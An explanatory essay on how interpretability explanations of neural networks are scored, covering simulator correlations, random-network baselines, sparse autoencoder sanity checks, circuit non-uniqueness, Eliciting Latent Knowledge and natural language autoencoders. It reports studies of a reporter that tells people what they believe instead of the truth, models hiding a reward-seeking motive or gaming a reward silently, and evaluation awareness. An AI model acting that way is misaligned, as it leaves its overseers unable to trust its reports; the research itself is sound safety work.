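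People also need grounds to trust the estimator, the algorithm that gives the verdict. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require it to check the explanation the way a proof-checking program verifies each step of a proof. Suppose training tried many sets of weights and kept one that behaved unusually by pure chance. The program that monitored the training can report this but can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the claim without checking it. Making explanations checkable could multiply the computation by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. ARC relies instead on a guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness in training.

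Experience can support such a guarantee only up to a point. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues checked their estimates against about 17 billion samples per network. Checking a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ the same way would take roughly 60 million times as many. For events this rare, people would have to trust the estimate because they understood why the method works. The estimator is far smaller than the network, and mathematicians could understand it without reading any explanations.

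A verdict without an explanation may still be hard to act on. *Returning to ARC* warns that people may one day be unable to tell whether their AI assistants have found a real threat or raised a false alarm. If a program reports a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and gives no readable reason, a company can retrain the model or delay its release, but it can't judge whether the program has made a mistake. A partial explanation that people could test would help, even if the estimate came from something much larger.

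The law is another reason to keep some explanations readable. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

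This is a right to understand the decision, and the article doesn't mention the workings of the network. A bank could explain that an automated score determined the result and that the applicant's income was the main factor, without describing any neurons. But the explanation also has to be true, and one about income would mislead the applicant if the score really depended on their postcode. The bank could check this by changing the postcode on the application and running the system again, without looking inside the network. That may be enough for a simple credit score. It is harder with a system that reads long documents, because there are too many possible changes to try. An explainer with access to the activations could suggest which ones to test.

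## What an explanation can be scored against

Learned explainers should improve with more computation, as chess programs did, if researchers can score explanations as easily and reliably as they can check who won a chess game or whether a photograph is labeled correctly. Otherwise, extra computation will produce explanations that score better without being truer.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Explanations can then be tested, because their predictions can turn out wrong. Researchers have scored explanations by how well a description predicts activations, or how well a set of parts reconstructs those activations. They have also tested how well an account predicts behaviour or the effect of an intervention, and whether an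 explainer finds something that somebody planted. A bad explanation can do well on any of these scores, though more easily on some than on others.

### Predicting activations from a description

OpenAI researchers introduced the first of these scores in 2023, and Transluce later used the same kind of test for its neuron descriptions. The score was the correlation between the neuron's real activity a on each token and the activity p that a second model, the simulator, predicted from the description:

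r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose the neuron's real activity on five words is 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists average 2. The differences from the average are −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0 for the real activity, and −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2 for the prediction. The products add up to 60 and the squares to 48 and 80, so r = 60/√(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97.

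A perfect prediction scores 1, so missing the fifth word entirely lowered the simulator's score by only 0.03. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 would have scored 0.97 too.

A more serious weakness is that the score depends on the test passages. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "trainers" in any sense, but its description says "people who train others". If all the test passages are about sports coaching, this description will score as well as the correct one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. One sparse autoencoder entry was most active on "trainers" in texts about a tennis club, medical training equipment and Asics shoes, but its machine-written label began with "Nouns denoting people who train others". Texts chosen to catch such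 mistakes, like those written by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, make it harder for a wrong description of this kind to score well.

The "trainers" entry has another peculiarity, which is that it came from a network nobody had trained.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish a trained network from a random one. They used Pythia, an open family of models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In others they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens, and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that a repeated token got a different input each time.

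The team trained sparse autoencoders on each version with 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder. Llama-3.1 70B wrote the descriptions. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and used the descriptions to judge whether the marks were in the right places, a test that takes less compute than simulation. For the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random networks scored relatively badly at the smallest size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The score was therefore least able to distinguish trained from random networks in the largest model, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to train explainers on it.

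This is probably because ordinary text already has structure that sparse autoencoders can find. Any particular word is rare, and a random network scrambles the numbers that represent it but still passes them on. An autoencoder can then recover an entry for "papers" or "Fest", and a description that names the word is accurate and scores high. But that score isn't evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

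Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many tokens activated each entry. Most entries in random networks responded to one token or a few, while the trained network's later layers had entries that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. The team therefore doesn't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also mention earlier work on chess games, in which the autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

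*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that the problem affects many other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the ones that would succeed by chance.

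The equivalent for networks is to run an analysis on a system that has learned nothing. When the language model BERT had random weights, a probe on its activations could still predict, better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on many random copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random copies and m is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. If 3 of 100 random copies do as well, p = 4/101 ≈ 0.04. If none does, p ≈ 0.01.

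On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly from those on the random copies. Individual words probably account for much of the random copies' success on the reviews. A review that contains "terrible" is usually negative, and a random network preserves much of the information about which words are in its input. Simple word counts did almost as well as the best methods in AxBench, apparently for the same reason.

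A comparison with random copies is easy to automate, and researchers could build it into the score used to train an explainer. It would remove explanations that fit any network, but researchers couldn't use it to choose among explanations that fit the trained network better than the random copies.

### Rebuilding activations

Researchers usually report how well a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations as explained variance:

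V = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

In the earlier example, an autoencoder could rebuild the activation (3, 4) perfectly from one direction or from two. If the network made it from one direction, the description with two is false but also scores 1. Researchers hope that limiting the number of active entries will exclude the false descriptions. Natural language autoencoders can likewise rebuild an activation well from a text that contains false claims.

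Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this hope on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. Some directions were common and others very rare, as seems to be the case in real networks. The researchers then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, setting the dictionary size and the number of active entries to their true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

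All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. They found almost entirely the most common directions, because these contribute most to the score. This bias is bad for safety, since the rare cases may be the dangerous ones. When the researchers made all the directions equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three still explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one matched only 3 of the 3,200.

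TopK differs from the others in how strictly it limits the number of active entries. This small design choice determined whether the autoencoder recovered the ground truth, but it barely affected the score. More training on the same score might not have helped the other three, because they had already found a different way to reconstruct the activations.

On real activations, from Google's Gemma-2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the right answer is unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, training could adjust them only slightly, so that each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). The researchers give these figures for the comparison:

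| Score | Ordinary training | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row comes from interventions, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. This is the most worrying result, because one would expect a causal test to be harder to pass with arbitrary directions.

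But only the version with adjustable directions came this close on every score. With completely fixed directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The adjustable version also had more freedom than "near random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one, so training could move each entry a long way towards something useful. The table shows that the scores barely distinguish good directions from mediocre ones, but it doesn't show that the directions don't matter. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

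### Several circuits for one behaviour

We can also score an explanation by using it to predict what the network will do. Predictive Concept Decoders train on a rough version of this score. For a circuit, researchers remove everything else from the network and count how often the circuit alone gives the same output as the full network. For an algorithm, they swap activations between runs, using Geiger's method. If 90 of 100 swaps give the predicted answer, the algorithm scores 0.9.

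These tests involve no human judgement, and an explanation that passes them all has earned some trust. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler steps:

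| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two algorithms can give the same answer for every input but reach it by different steps. For example, one computes "A or B" and "A and B", and answers yes when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers yes when either is true. When A and B are both true, both steps of the first algorithm give true and both steps of the second give false, so looking inside a network that gives these answers should show which algorithm it uses.

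The tests did not single out one explanation of the network. It was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit, and 85 different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logical steps, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers then tested two algorithms by swapping activations between runs on different inputs. They found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed perfectly, and each algorithm passed in at least one place.

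The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew. Going from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations per network from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and a set of neurons from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

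These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently. They also discuss the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation predicts and controls the network, which seems right for many purposes. Each of the 159 matches correctly predicts the effect of swapping the activations it identifies, and those predictions can all be true together. The matches conflict only when someone also claims that one of them is the algorithm the network really uses.

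More computation can make a false discovery more likely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the chance of finding a spurious explanation that fits the data grows with the number of explanations a method can consider. A method that can match an algorithm to activations flexibly enough can score well on swaps even in networks that don't carry out the algorithm. Testing more kinds of swaps would help, but nobody knows in advance which kinds will distinguish the candidate explanations.

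Small decisions in the analysis can also determine whether two networks seem to share a mechanism. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to choose the next step of short logical proofs. One model was ordinary, and another had 75% of its weights forced to zero during training. They extracted circuits from both and listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each. They then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists that share eight heads score 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

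The models scored 0.666 on average, largely because of how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the program took these in numerical order, so it was likely to choose the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, with the same models and circuits, the score fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head per pair of lists. The original score is therefore weak evidence that the models solve the problems with much the same heads.

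Other comparisons were more stable. Repeated extractions agreed on which of several starting points for a later stage of training led to larger circuits, but agreement about size doesn't show that the extractions found the same parts. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the overlap in groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size. An explainer rewarded for agreeing with an earlier analysis could therefore do well by choosing about the right number of parts.

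### Planted facts and flaws

If researchers put something into a network, they know what a correct explanation should mention. Khan and colleagues used 84 small networks that carried out known programs, and Huang and colleagues planted a fact, the "top-secret shortcut", in a prompt. Korznikov and colleagues did the same with directions, using artificial activations. Of the four scores, this is the closest to a win in chess, because the correct answer depends on what somebody did to the network, not on how convincing the explanation sounds.

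Scoring an explainer against planted flaws still requires a careful test. If researchers trained ten models to flatter users, an explainer that reports flattery in every model would score perfectly, so they would need to include models without the habit and count false alarms. They would also need to vary the flaws, or training would reward the explainer for learning which flaws researchers tend to plant. An explainer might also discover the flattery by talking to the model, without learning anything about the mechanism. That is fine for an audit but does not validate an explanation of the model's internals.

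The larger worry is that success may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted. A flaw added through brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that developed throughout a model's training. Researchers can test the explainer on subtler planted flaws, but only on those they can think of and know how to produce.

### The guarded vault

Explanations are hardest to score when the model represents a fact that the judges don't know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then chooses actions after which the diamond will appear safe.

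Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the video still sees a diamond. The predictor may well represent the theft, because forecasting the video requires tracking what happens in the vault. People would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

People could train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. They would get the correct answers for training by watching videos and judging for themselves. A reporter could do well either by translating what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer, or by predicting what a person who watched the video would believe and giving that as its answer.

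If people judge all 1,000 training videos correctly, both reporters get 1,000 out of 1,000, so their scores give no reason to select the honest one. If the thieves fool people in ten videos, the honest reporter matches the training answers only 990 times, while the one that imitates people still matches all 1,000. More data of the same kind would widen the gap. Human labels broke the tie between right and wrong names in the example of the four clusters and four words, but here they give the imitator the higher score.

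Better labels would help, and people could get them by inspecting the vault or having other AI systems check the videos. But the problem remains for any theft too sophisticated for these checks to detect. Researchers could also favour simpler reporters, hoping that imitating a person's beliefs is more complicated than telling the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that telling the truth might be more complicated if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, because the reporter would have to translate between them. They looked for strategies that would work even in the worst case, and they could describe a way that each one they considered might fail. This doesn't show how often training would produce the dishonest reporter in practice.

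The argument applies to any explainer that learns from answers people have judged. It applies less strongly to LatentQA, where the instruction in the prompt determines the right answer. But LatentQA can supply answers only about things that someone can write in a prompt.

### How far interventions reach

One reply to worries like these is Transluce's proposal to check claims by changing the network. To test a reporter's claim that a certain direction represents the diamond's presence, researchers can change the activations along that direction and see what the AI does. If the claim is correct, the AI should, for instance, stop guarding an empty pedestal. The score doesn't depend on whether people find the explanation plausible.

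Some of the problems in Sheng and Fu's study needed one logical rule and others needed a combination, such as proving "p and q, or r" from p and q. The circuits for combinations contained parts that were missing from the circuits for the single rules. If these extra parts help the model combine rules, removing them should lower accuracy on the combined proofs but not on the simple ones. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the matching simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or more. The size of the effect varied a lot between tasks, but the prediction could have failed, so its success is much stronger evidence than the overlap between lists of heads.

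Interventions can make a correct explanation look wrong or a wrong one look correct. Switching off a part may change nothing because other parts compensate, so a correct explanation of what that part does can fail the test. An intervention can also push the network into a state it never reaches by itself and activate a pathway that is normally inactive. An explanation can then correctly predict the result of the experiment but misdescribe how the network ordinarily works. Testing many interventions, and keeping the changed activations close to ones that occur naturally, should reduce both errors.

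Interventions are best at checking claims about effects, for example that changing certain activations will change a certain answer. For these claims, explainers have something like the rules of chess, and there is good reason to expect search and learning to get better at them with more computation. In the vault example, an explainer must also work out what a direction means. One direction might represent "the diamond is in the vault" and another "the camera will show a diamond". In ordinary scenes, these statements are either both true or both false, so an explainer could confuse the two directions and still predict most experiments correctly.

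To tell them apart, someone has to create a case in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. The vault's owners can do this by removing the diamond and hanging up a picture of it. They then know the truth without relying on the video, and a reporter that describes what the video shows will give the wrong answer. This is another planted fact, and it can catch every kind of deception that people know how to stage. If a thief used a method nobody had imagined, the owners would have to hope that a reporter that was honest in all the staged cases would also be honest in this one.

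## Where the words come from when a language model explains activations

A loss that depends only on a network's activations can't determine which English words correctly describe them, as the example of the four clusters and four words showed. Yet *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports a method that trains on such a loss and produces English that people can mostly follow. One language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from the description. After a preparatory stage, the models train without any example descriptions. If computation produced the words, the claim that computation does not supply human concepts (R2) would be false.

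### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it represents an activation as a short text instead of a list of active dictionary entries. The first of its two models, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through. It receives only the description and outputs a vector of the same length as the activation.

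Let h be an activation, scaled to length 1, let z be a description that the verbalizer writes for it, and let R(z) be the reconstructor's output. The loss is the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

over activations from a large body of text. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is the same measure that researchers use for sparse autoencoders. If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the natural language autoencoder gives 0.15, it explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

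The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each step moves R(z) a little closer to h. The verbalizer outputs separate words, which can't be adjusted gradually, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor's error on each one determines its reward. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The average is 0.3, so training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the other two about as likely as before.

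This stage of training raised the variance explained from between 0.3 and 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The increase was roughly linear in the logarithm of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the increase from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 H100 processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. The score improves with more computation and needs no human labels, which fits the bitter lesson, but each equal gain takes several times as much computation as the one before.

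### Why the descriptions are in English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Training could produce any code that lets the reconstructor recover the numbers. This happened in some early runs, where the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising.

The descriptions are in English partly because both models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of a language model, which has learned from human text how people use words. But the copied verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token, so at first it writes nonsense. The team therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text, mostly of the kind used to train language models, and lists the four or five features of each that would most help a model predict what comes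 next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from this starting point. In its simplest form, the verbalizer tries to maximise the average of

−‖h − R(z)‖² − β ln[π(z | h) / π₀(z | h)],

where π is the probability that it now gives to a description, π₀ is the probability it gave after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a strange description a hundred times as likely as it was, the penalty for writing it is β ln 100 ≈ 4.6β. Ordinary English costs little, because it was already likely. The penalty does the same job as the language model's probabilities in the four-word example, where they broke the tie between equally good assignments.

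The starting point seems to matter a great deal. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Turner in which different starting points led to similar reconstruction but descriptions that differed in plausibility. If reconstruction determined the words, those differences should have disappeared with training.

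The warm start also influences what the descriptions are about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude to write summaries focused on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the text. When a verbalizer later writes that a model is planning or expecting something, it is partly repeating a way of talking that it learned from Claude's guesses. The verbalizer also kept the summaries' layout of short paragraphs with bold headings throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases and that they did not study them carefully.

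### What training on activations adds

Reinforcement learning seems to add to the content that comes from the warm start. The team found that descriptions became more informative on all five of its tests as training continued, for each of three Claude models. Some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying texts from the descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing stages of training than for showing what the method can do that others can't.

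Lek and colleagues, who have no connection with Anthropic, repeated the training on three open models and found a clearer improvement. They had a language model answer questions, such as who lent a book to whom, using either the right description or the description of a closely related text with the opposite answer. After the warm start, the right description typically made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as likely as the wrong description did. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between 3 and 11. Training on activations therefore added specific information that the warm-started verbalizers had left out.

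Descriptions of a model's activations can even help that same model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to guess the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of a person who wrote an essay in English. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. It evidently represented more about the writers than it could report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so this test can reveal less about a stronger model. Bazzani was on an Anthropic fellowship, and Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original paper, so this is not an independent evaluation.

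In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, all the scores rose steeply during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, but two then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One measured how often the descriptions named a plausible technique for a mathematics problem, and the other was the test with the period of books. The researchers suggest that training replaces information of little use to the reconstructor with information that helps it more, even if an auditor would have preferred the original information.

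The quality of the writing also fell steadily in Anthropic's own tests, while the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that both unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation with variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, although any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, more than three-quarters of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text. For a text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered three other names. The verbalizer had conveyed that the passage was about a person's real name, which was useful to the reconstructor, but had invented the names.

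A better objective might correct some of this. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly calls it horizontal. The average of left and right is zero, so the description doesn't help a reconstructor that must give a single best guess. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trained it to remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to infer that the activation points right. Descriptions trained this way kept much of the gain in usefulness and had fewer writing defects, and their unsupported claims increased less.

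Bazzani and Mossing tried to reward truth directly by having Claude Opus 4.8, another model trained on human writing, check the descriptions against the text. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. Applying the reward only for the last 50 rounds improved accuracy with little loss of detail.

### Words that work for the reconstructor

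The false details in the descriptions could mean that the two models use English words as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes would have broken a code that relied on the choice of synonyms or the order of sentences, but they only slightly reduced the variance explained, and the drops did not grow over training.

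These tests are less likely to catch a word with a consistent but false meaning. If the verbalizer always wrote "law" for French texts, a paraphrase would still be about law, and the reconstructor could still turn it into the right activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such wording in small artificial systems, where the texts came from templates with a few changeable details, so the true content was always known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently developed their own meanings for these statements during training. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of statements about the code-carrying details that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their influence.

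Dingeto examined one of Anthropic's released autoencoders, which describes activations of a full-sized model, Qwen-2.5-7B. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions with a false one and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. The true share could be higher because the method isn't very sensitive, but the reconstruction clearly depended much more on the general subject than on the details. It held up when the descriptions were paraphrased but failed when Dingeto hid the content words. A high score for a whole description is therefore poor evidence that any particular sentence in it is true.

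Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this problem is built into the method. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. An auditor cares about the second claim, but the reconstructor might do equally well if that claim were false or missing.

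Anthropic's team had hoped that reconstruction would favour true claims. When the team deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject, since true claims are usually the closest. The results were also noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the text, not about what the model was thinking or deciding.

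### Editing a description to change the model

Experiments on the model give better evidence that the words have their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half of the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

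In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. This produced more odd numbers than adding a random direction. If the verbalizer and the reconstructor had swapped the meanings of these words, the edit should have had the opposite effect. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Claude's public interface.

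Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection but doubt that the description had revealed a belief. The added direction might act on the model much as a new instruction in the prompt would. They raise the same doubt about tests of whether Claude knows it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions indicated this awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the figure. But a direction that represented only the artificial style of benchmark questions would behave in the same way, so the evidence may not justify the word "aware".

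The descriptions have also led people to facts they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and it then found such examples.

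Anthropic also ran an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Without access to the training data, agents that could use natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents that had other tools. The improvement depended on which layer people chose, because explanations from an autoencoder trained at a later layer didn't mention the motive.

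This method has been less successful at predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and others in which several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. People most often want an explanation to answer this kind of question.

### Explainers that learn from known answers

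Other trained explainers learn their wording from examples with known answers. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. LatentQA uses the same approach with less varied training. *Activation Oracles* reports that the added variety helps the oracles with unfamiliar tasks, and that they match or beat earlier methods on auditing tests.

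A question directs the explainer to what the user wants to know, but the explainer can also use it to guess the answer. If someone asks whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question suggests it. The verbalizer had no such hint in the Russian case, so its answer is stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points, and the oracles confidently made up answers. The researchers acknowledge that their simple training method probably made both problems worse.

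Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also describe made-up and vague answers as serious problems. They say oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle may recover the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. They trained oracles on text that the model under study had written, improved the conversational data, supplied activations from more layers and changed how the activations enter the oracle. These changes made the oracles noticeably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

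In another approach, existing interpretability methods provide the answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what activates a direction in Llama-3.1-8B, to predict what happens when researchers replace some of its activations, and to say which words in a prompt affected its answer. Experiments on the network settle the second and third questions without any human judgement. For the first, the team used existing labels for sparse autoencoder entries and compared several explainers:

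| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Match with existing labels (0 to 100) | Score on full activations (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained after aligning its activations with the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |
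| Label of the most similar direction in the training data | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The first column gives a language model's judgment of how closely each description matched the existing label. The second column gives the simulator's correlation score, multiplied by 100, for whole activations, a kind of input the explainers had not trained on.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama is the more capable language model, but it explained the small Llama less well than the small Llama explained itself. On whole activations, it did worse than even a small Llama with no training, although the untrained model's score is inflated because it is the best of five attempts. So an explainer needs more than a good command of English. It also has to connect words with this particular network's directions, and the network has already learned many of those connections by predicting human text. Li and colleagues describe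 this as privileged access to one's own internals, but "similarity" may be a better word, since Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, explained its successor about as well as the successor explained itself.

This result bears on the natural language autoencoder, whose two models also start as copies of the network they describe. The English in the descriptions comes from human writing, and so does much of the match between English words and activations, because the network was trained on that writing. The result also suggests that a larger explainer will not necessarily do better. But the team reduced the large Llama's handicap by aligning its activations with those of the small one, and that alignment is itself learned, so the obstacle may be temporary.

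### Human text or computation

Whether these methods count for or against the bitter lesson depends on whose knowledge the lesson is about. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers notes that Sutton's essay discusses the knowledge researchers build into their programs, which leaves a loophole for knowledge in the training data. A chess program can produce as many games as it needs by playing itself, but language models learn from text that people had to write. Rogers argues that scaling these models has made the field more dependent on human knowledge while giving researchers less control over that knowledge. On this view, a model has to depend on human knowledge whenever such knowledge is a large part of what it must capture.

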